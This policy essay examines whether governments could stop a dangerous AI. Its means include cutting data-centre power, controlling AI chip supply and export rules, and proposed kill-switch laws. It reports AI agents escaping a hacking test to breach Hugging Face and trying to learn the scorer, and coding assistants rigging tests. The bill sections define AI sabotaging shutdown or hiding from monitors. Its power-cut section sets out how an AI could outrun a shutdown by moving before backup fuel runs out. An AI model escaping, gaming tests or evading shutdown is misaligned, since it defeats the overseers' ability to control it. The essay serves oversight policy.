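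In July 2024 a faulty power line in the region caused several brief voltage dips. About 60 data centres, together using 1.5 gigawatts (more than a large nuclear reactor produces), switched to their generators within moments. Many had protective systems that disconnected them from the grid after three dips in a minute. The sites did not reconnect automatically and stayed off the grid for several hours, according to *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

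The same thing happened on 22 July 2026, after equipment failed on a transmission line in Ashburn. Early reports put the loss at a little over 3 gigawatts. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts it at 3.8 and reports that it was the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said that it had not disconnected anybody. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (The Energy News Beat, 2026) quotes its statement that the data centres' "own control systems transferred them to backup power".

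If a utility cut the supply on purpose, the backup generators would start, as they do in an accidental outage. They would eventually run out of fuel, but operators commonly store enough for a day or more and arrange for further deliveries. Officials who wanted the machines off would also have to stop the fuel lorries or send people into the building, and each of those steps needs its own legal basis.

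The July event also affected other electricity users, because suddenly removing that much demand upsets the balance between supply and demand that keeps a grid stable. The Energy News Beat describes lights flickering for about ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and down to Miami. The grid recovered without a large blackout. A government that cut off a whole region's data centres at once would be deliberately repeating that shock, so engineers would want to do it in stages, and an AI could use the extra time.

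Grid authorities are now trying to keep data centres from disconnecting so easily. PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large users to stay connected through short disturbances. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon, and points to the investigation of the 2024 event by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. Even in an emergency, PJM's plan is to keep the computers running on the data centres' own generators. During a heatwave a couple of weeks before the July event, ServerNews reports, PJM warned data centres for the first time that it might ask them to switch to those generators, though it never had to.

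Whether cutting the power would work comes down to a race:

T(find) + T(order) + T(backup) < T(move)

Cutting the power works only if locating the AI, obtaining and delivering an order, and exhausting the backup supply take less time than the AI needs to establish itself somewhere else. Suppose it takes half a day to find the building, a day to get an order and two days for the generators to run dry. The AI must then be unable to move for three and a half days. If the building's operator cooperates, it can switch off the servers directly, which removes the two days of generator time and most of the time for the order. Even then it can take hours, as it did when OpenAI's staff stopped their own agent in September.

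Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power would probably fail against those. Cutting the network first could hold an AI in place while the power ran down, which is a good reason to prepare both steps together. Cutting the network first could also give officials time to win over the operator.

### How few machines an AI needs

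Colgan and colleagues list five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the building, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the building is hard because far more places can run a model than could have trained it, and they are smaller and less conspicuous.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it published in July 2024, on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model consists of 405 billion numbers, which fill 405 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model, and Meta released a compressed version for this purpose. Running the model takes about one two-thousandth of the chips used to train it.

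The gap is so wide because training has to work through trillions of words and repeatedly adjust all 405 billion of the model's weights, with the chips constantly exchanging results. Meta put the total at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Answering questions doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes roughly two operations per weight, or about 8 × 10¹¹, to produce each word or part of a word. Training the model therefore took as much arithmetic as writing some 47 trillion word-pieces with it.

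An eight-GPU server draws around 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply, and no utility would identify it from billing data. But one server can do only a limited amount of work, so an AI that wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies of itself would still need large data centres. Shutting those down could limit the harm an escaped AI did, even if a few copies survived elsewhere.

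A fairly small number of owners control those sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues with the research group Epoch AI, found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its dataset by March 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Governments and universities held most of the rest. About 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total and was more complete for some countries than for others.

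Owners and users of data centres are often different companies. Amazon's staff, for example, could switch off some of the machines that run Claude. Amazon has a reason not to because it owns a stake in Anthropic, and it would also want to protect its other customers. If the American share is anywhere near three quarters, a few American cloud companies acting together would have more practical control over running AI systems than any utility. The US government could put pressure on them, but it has no similar power over the owners of data centres in China.

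Open-weight models remove even this possibility, because a lab can take down the web page and change the licence but cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's removal requests did not recover the copies.

The models anyone can download are not far behind those that labs can still withdraw. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months on its index of general ability. Earlier that year it found that a model small enough to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card could match the best models from six to twelve months before. Both estimates rest on test scores, which may overstate what smaller models can do, and the lag could be longer for a specialised skill such as hacking. Still, an emergency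 stop on a lab's newest model may work for only months before someone else's open model can do the same things, and nobody can stop that model everywhere.

### Stopping an AI that is everywhere

In a 2025 paper, Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called stopping AI on a global scale almost impossible, examined three things governments could try if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. They could shut down the whole internet, release specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one, or set off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would burn out electronics over a vast area. He found that all three have serious drawbacks or risks and might not work. The pulse would also wreck the power grid that people depend on, and the specialised AI might itself escape control.

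Nobody is in a position to order a global internet shutdown. The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange routing information, so when one route closes, traffic takes another. Governments have shut it down in one country at a time. Egypt's government took most of the country offline in a single night in January 2011 by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. A worldwide shutdown would need rival governments and thousands of companies to act at about the same moment, and it would cut the links they were using to coordinate. Copies of the AI inside disconnected data centres would keep running.

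Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that the impossible cases call for investment now to reduce what an AI could attack. One example would be enabling hospitals and utilities to run safely without the internet. This preparation does not depend on anyone having the authority to shut anything down.

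### States that hold back new sites

Control over electricity gives people much more leverage over AI's growth than over an AI that has escaped. Training the most capable models takes enormous, conspicuous sites that need permission to connect to the grid. Builders wait months or years for that permission, so the people deciding have time to refuse it, which they might not have when trying to stop an escaped AI.

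States have already used this power. In April 2026 President Trump made two findings under the Defense Production Act that treated the grid and large energy projects as essential to national defence. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that less than three months later Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. In August Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. The New York and Texas measures delayed sites that were not yet connected and did not affect those already running.

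In her order, Hochul justified the pause as a way to protect New Yorkers from paying, through their electricity bills, for power lines and other equipment built for customers who might never arrive. The worry is reasonable, since developers often propose the same project to several utilities before choosing a location, and War on the Rocks reports that federal regulators have warned of double counting. But this practice also weakens a state's leverage, because a developer considering three sites can drop the one in New York. A single state can slow building within its borders, but much of that building will move elsewhere unless neighbouring states join in.

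No regulator covers the whole power system. Federal regulators and regional grid operators govern the wholesale side, while states mostly control retail prices and local lines. War on the Rocks describes this division in discussing who bears the cost of demand that may never appear, but the same division would hinder anyone who wanted to use grid connections to slow AI. The federal government also wants more data centres, and would probably resist a state that tried to restrict them for AI safety, which has far fewer voters behind it than lower bills.

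Delay also gives companies a reason to leave the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt site that Amazon is developing in West Texas, which would run on its own gas power, and another of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with Chevron 30 miles away. A utility could not cut off either site, because neither would have a grid connection. Officials would have to deal with the gas supplier or the company itself.

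Off-grid sites would still depend on outside suppliers. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that they need many of the same scarce components as grid-connected sites, especially for generating power, and that few companies supply them. Those companies, like the chip makers, could slow the building of new sites, but they could do little about a turbine that is already running, at least until it needed a part.

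Pomerantz, who runs the newsletter *Utility Watch*, wants governments to offer data centres faster access to the grid if they operate and pay for their power in ways that benefit other customers. His concern is household bills, but a state could use the same bargain to require a tested way of shutting the site down, including its generators. The best time to ask is before the site is connected, while the company still needs something from the state. Pomerantz expects utilities to fight even his own proposal, which concerns only bills.

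## Who controls the supply of AI chips

A government that cannot quickly cut the power to a data centre could still keep new chips out of it. Advanced AI chips pass through so few companies that the United States and four of its partners, acting together, could stop most of the supply. This is the best evidence against the claim that nobody holds enough leverage over AI. But halting sales would not affect chips already running. The United States has also used its control mostly to hold back China, and has sometimes given some of it up in exchange for money or goodwill.

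### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print fine patterns by exposing the wafer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. ASML makes most DUV machines too, though Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell lithography machines.

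ASML's most important customer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, Google and Amazon design most of the rest, and TSMC makes the chips for all three. A government that controlled TSMC would therefore control nearly all of the supply outside China, including the large part that Nvidia doesn't design.

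The shares in the table are the latest firm estimates, from the market researchers TrendForce (chipmaking) and Counterpoint Research (memory), and from Epoch AI (Nvidia). They date from mid-2025 to early 2026, and the memory shares in particular change quickly.

| Stage | Company and share | Government |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Making the processor | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue and roughly 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan |
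| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Samsung 17% | South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron, 21% | United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of the world's AI computing power | United States |

### How American rules reach foreign companies

US export law applies to foreigners as well as Americans. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the law covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal amount of American content. The foreign direct product rule also covers some goods with no American content if they were made with American technology or equipment.

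The United States can forbid TSMC to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, even chips that never enter the country, because TSMC's factories use American machines. It did so in May 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law-firm note from Mondaq, describes how the rules of October 2023 barred chip factories anywhere from supplying companies on an American blacklist. Foreign firms obey mainly because they need American machines, software and customers.

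Even so, Washington has sometimes had no legal way to stop a sale. During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was waiting for an EUV machine that contained too little American content for US rules to apply. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article by amuse on X that defends Trump's freedom to bargain with allies, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch Prime Minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that the Dutch have barred EUV sales to China since 2019 and sales of the best DUV machines since 2023.

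The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the ban to most of the remaining DUV machines. Allies would have some months to adopt equivalent rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026 (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and those sales help pay for the research that keeps the company ahead.

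Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also have to cooperate. In 2024, four years after TSMC stopped serving Huawei, researchers took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor that TSMC had made for a different customer. Taiwan's officials are best placed to catch such orders, and in 2025 they added Huawei to their export control list. South Korean firms make about four fifths of the world's HBM and run memory factories in China that need American permission to import equipment. Washington can use that permission to pressure the firms, and Seoul has a reason to bargain over it. Japan licenses Nikon's and Canon's exports to China, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. Without that licensing, Chinese factories could turn to Nikon and Canon for machines that ASML is not allowed to sell.

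ASML can also affect machines it has already delivered, because they need regular servicing. According to IO+, an unserviced machine's yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, starts to suffer after 12 to 18 months. The original MATCH Act would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version cleared in December would let companies service them with American permission. Hindustan Times reports a lithography specialist's warning that a ban would probably lead a Chinese rival to hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

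### What remains when deliveries stop

AI chips don't need comparable servicing from their maker, so if sales stopped, the number in use would take years to fall. Suppose that deliveries of AI computing power have tripled every year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of the world's total, and that a chip lasts five years, the low end of AI Impacts' range. If the first year's deliveries count as 1, the five years' deliveries are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, a total of 121. About two thirds of the capacity would then be less than a year old and have more than four years left.

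If all deliveries then stop, the oldest batch wears out within a year, leaving 120 of the 121 units (99%). After three years, the three oldest batches have worn out and 108 units (89%) remain. After five years, none remain. If chips last seven years, 89% are still running after five years by the same calculation.

A ban that covered spare parts and repairs would work faster. IBM's reported hardware failure rates were 2–5% a month. The table shows how much capacity would survive at those rates if nobody could repair anything, although in practice owners would take parts from broken machines to fix others.

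| Capacity, if the day deliveries stop = 100 | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips last seven years | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| Chips last five years | 99 | 89 | 0 |
| 2% fail each month, no repairs | 78 | 48 | 30 |
| 5% fail each month, no repairs | 54 | 16 | 5 |
| Deliveries continue and capacity triples each year | 300 | 2,700 | 24,300 |

The halt in deliveries has a much larger effect on growth. If chips last five years and capacity would otherwise have tripled each year, a three-year halt would leave capacity at about a thirtieth of the level it would have reached. Growth may be slower than that, because power plants and chip factories take years to build. But even if capacity only doubled each year, it would rise from 100 to 800 in three years with deliveries, and fall to 77 without them.

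Better software would offset some of this. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, the 89% of capacity left after three years would match 24 times the original capacity running the original software. Progress would probably slow if researchers had no new chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

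A halt in sales would work much better for a conditional slowdown than for an emergency stop. It would also have to cover American companies, which buy more of these chips than anyone else, and the US government has never tried to halt sales to them.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the Trump administration barred H20 sales to China in April 2025, as it raised tariffs on the country, and reversed the ban three months later. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge because of the April decision. In August the administration set the price of the licences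 at 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China.

In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25%. Money was one reason, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happned* reports another: officials thought that selling the H200 while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips might weaken China's drive to make its own chips.

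US law forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence. The administration therefore required the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing, and charged a 25% import tariff when they arrived. The Congressional Research Service finds it debatable whether either the export law or the tariff law permits this. But a chip company that won a lawsuit against the tariff might lose its licences, so the companies with the most at stake have little reason to sue.

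The rule took effect in January 2026 and capped sales to China at half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers. It also protected American labs' access to chips by requiring that exports not reduce the supply available to American customers.

Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China by late February, according to an official's testimony quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips by May, but they held off after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden weaknesses.

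In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, including the H200 and related products. A 25% tariff on those sales would have raised about $600 million. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter. The Chinese government preferred to leave them there rather than let its companies depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

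On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments of AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned days earlier after a scandal and returned 11 days later. Eastland reports that the scandal involved a woman whose company was under investigation for breaking export controls. The scandal also revived bills that had been stuck in Congress for more than a year.

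Early in December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump had suggested he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced.

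Officials also disagreed among themselves. The Commerce Department issued a new restriction on 16 November with a notice that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the restriction. Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Asked about the disagreement, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

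China has its own leverage, and it dominates the supply of rare earths. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end that month. In 2025 Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended American controls to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. An American president who tightens chip controls has to consider what China might withhold in return.

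Nvidia can also pressure its own government. Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat an earlier bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Huang now says that the best chips should go to American companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a monopoly at any level of the industry could weaken the government's power if one AI provider became too big to fail.

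### Smuggled and rented chips

Export controls govern the sale of a chip, but nobody can see where it goes afterwards. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over allegations that $300 million of servers took a similar route with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing this trade, notes that investigators reconstructed these cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

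The paper also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached forbidden destinations in the three months to July 2025. That is more than 40% of what Nvidia sold to China under licence in its best quarter of 2026. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that would be 25,000 chips, more than the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. For 2024, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

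Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's November restriction covers data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

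The new rule lets Washington restrict the use of some chips that have already been exported. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission to start using installed chips to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A foreign operator that refused to comply would keep its working chips but might be unable to buy more. The rule also revives the legal question of whether remote use counts as an export, which the order against the Claude models raised.

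### China's own chips

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Hindustan Times reports that about 40% of these chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so each good chip takes twice as much of a wafer. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control agency, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In the autumn of 2026, three times that many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

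China's supply of lithography machines is also limited. VietTimes counts 343 DUV machines that China had imported from ASML by early 2026, and puts China's own production at about five a year. China has made more progress in other areas. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. In September the memory maker CXMT began mass production of an advanced type of memory without EUV machines.

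Critics of the controls cite these gains as proof that restrictions hasten the rise of Chinese competitors, and restrictions do give Chinese factories a reason to buy local tools they would otherwise reject. But Beijing had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, years before the controls, and it turned the H200s away when Washington was willing to sell them. A looser American policy might have slowed Chinese chipmakers less than its supporters hoped.

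### Does the narrow supply chain make AI governable?

Barnett thinks governments could jointly control AI chips if they act soon. He proposes an international agreement under which states would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track production so that new chips went only to those sites, and forbid training runs above a set size. Tracking production is feasible because a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder, especially smuggled ones with no records. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

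Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that restricting a technology requires an input that nobody can get elsewhere. The United States and Britain could buy up most of the richest uranium ore in the 1940s, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips are smuggled and that the lead of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary. In their view, export controls provide time, and the question is how to use it. They add that if open models are good enough for most business and military uses, states will have less need for the best chips.

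*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes research finding that buyers cut off from the best chips turn first to smugglers, uncontrolled chips and rented computing, and later to larger numbers of weaker chips. SMIC's willingness to accept a 40% yield shows that a state will tolerate inefficient production when it cares more about supply than cost.

Barnett's proposal can survive some of this leakage because it only has to make the largest training runs impossible to hide, not keep AI away from a country. But if the estimate of $1 billion in three months is right, smugglers could supply enough chips for a large secret run, so a treaty that relied on counting new chips would start with a serious gap. Falling training costs would widen that gap every year. The supply chain offers the most control now, while chips are scarce and few companies can make them, so Barnett's timing makes sense even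 if Horowitz and Kahn are right that the advantage won't last.

Congress is trying to close part of the gap. The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills attached to the defence package, would require exported AI chips to include a way to check whether they had moved to a forbidden country. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in late November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that reports where its processors are. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, so owners who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips first. The version Rehman criticized also gave the Commerce Department a year to issue the requirement.

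Knowing where a chip is doesn't let anyone switch it off, but engineers have proposed chips that would stop working unless they regularly received fresh authorisation. Whoever issued the authorisations could disable chips already installed, which no government can do today by controlling sales. Foreign buyers would have good reason to refuse such chips, as Beijing did with the H200 on the mere suspicion that it had hidden weaknesses.

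## Bills that would name someone to order a shutdown

No American law clearly allows anyone to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI, so the officials who took two Claude models offline in June 2026 had to stretch export rules written for a different purpose. Lawmakers in Washington and California have since proposed such a power, and each proposal would name an official who could use it against particular models. The European Union already has a slower version. The definitions and deadlines in each proposal would determine whether the official could act in time and against the right model.

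### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their own models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would get no direct access to companies' servers, so the companies would have to carry out the order.

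The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill also covers any company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so the thresholds could change.

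An order requires a "covered incident". This means one of four things happening outside red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
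- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the second of these requires harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone died. The fourth is very broad, since a coding assistant that rigs its tests instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and many assistants have done that. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

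The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects computer networks. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order could tell a company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider gentler measures when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. These include slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

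After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

A company that broke the bill's rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order. The Secretary would have to give notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing either. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. For one with revenue of $20 billion, it is just over a third of a day's revenue, so shutting down its main product might cost more than paying the fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and few companies would defy a federal judge.

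The bill also forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but a broken shutdown mechanism is also a technical defect. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to trigger in September. On a literal reading, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency could fix it within 30 days and owe nothing.

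A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review it. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

### The Hugging Face breach under the bill's definitions

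On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass the bill this year because the most advanced closed models were already breaking into other companies' systems (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the copy of the bill on his website has a drafting date of 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days later, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. The drafters cannot have had that breach in mind, which may explain why it fits their definitions poorly.

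The agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of structured testing and therefore not a covered incident. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet. The government's reading is more natural, because nobody was testing Hugging Face. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and a company facing an order would have a strong incentive to rely on that phrase.

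The third-party test is also hard to apply because the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI had opened the GPT-5.6 family to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack began, although the German broadcaster DW described Sol as a pre-release model. Sol therefore passes the test, but the unreleased model fails it if the test applies to each model separately. The wording also supports treating OpenAI as a covered company because of its other products, in which case an order might reach the unreleased model too.

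The revenue threshold creates a similar problem. The company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and GPT-5.6 earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase refers to one model, OpenAI would not be covered for Sol until 2027, and labs replace their best models so often that the newest would nearly always be exempt. Lieu and Moran presumably meant a company's whole AI business. The Secretary could settle this in the first update of the definitions, but it would be safer to settle it in the bill.

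The breach would also have to match one of the four kinds of incident. It is not known to have killed anyone or caused damage near $100 million. The agents did pursue something OpenAI had not intended, since METR concluded in its August investigation that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI might reply that it had told them to do well on the test and that only their methods were wrong. The government would probably win that argument, because the bill lists getting around restrictions without permission as an example of lost control.

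Even so, an order would have come too late to stop the attack, which ended on 13 July, a week before anyone at OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The company would then have had 15 days to report, until 4 August, and by that date it had already restricted its frontier models. The bill would mainly have made OpenAI preserve its records and let officials check its repairs, instead of leaving the company to decide alone when it was safe to resume.

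### The AI Emergency Button Act

Another bill in Congress, the AI Emergency Button Act, reportedly leaves the shutdown decision mainly with developers, who know their own systems and can act faster than a Secretary who has to consult two colleagues. But developers can already switch off the models they run, and leaving the decision with them does little about the case that worries people most, in which a company sees the warning and decides that a shutdown would cost too much.

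Neither bill had become law by mid-November, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still criticising Washington for having no meaningful AI oversight. Congressional leaders did not include either one among the AI bills they attached to the annual defence bill in early December. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

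### California's recommendations

In 2024 Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. He returned to the issue on 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins and a public warning from a departing Anthropic researcher that AI could "kill all humans". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he signed an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations by 16 November. The order did not require companies to install anything. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) adds that Newsom asked in the order whether a kill switch was technically feasible and whether independent testers could keep checking that it worked.

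The agencies, advised by four outside experts, recommended that California have its own shutdown power. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, describes a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

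California could therefore act on a threat, while the federal bill requires the Secretary to find that an incident has already occurred. That matters a great deal if the first serious incident is also the worst one. But evidence of a threat is harder to judge than an incident, and officials would depend on people inside the companies for that evidence. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations address this by requiring developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, strengthening protection for whistleblowers, and licensing the auditors who test models.

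The state might also assign auditors to companies, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a client that chose it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The responsible state agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent testing organisations and until December 2027 to finish key work on a register of auditors.

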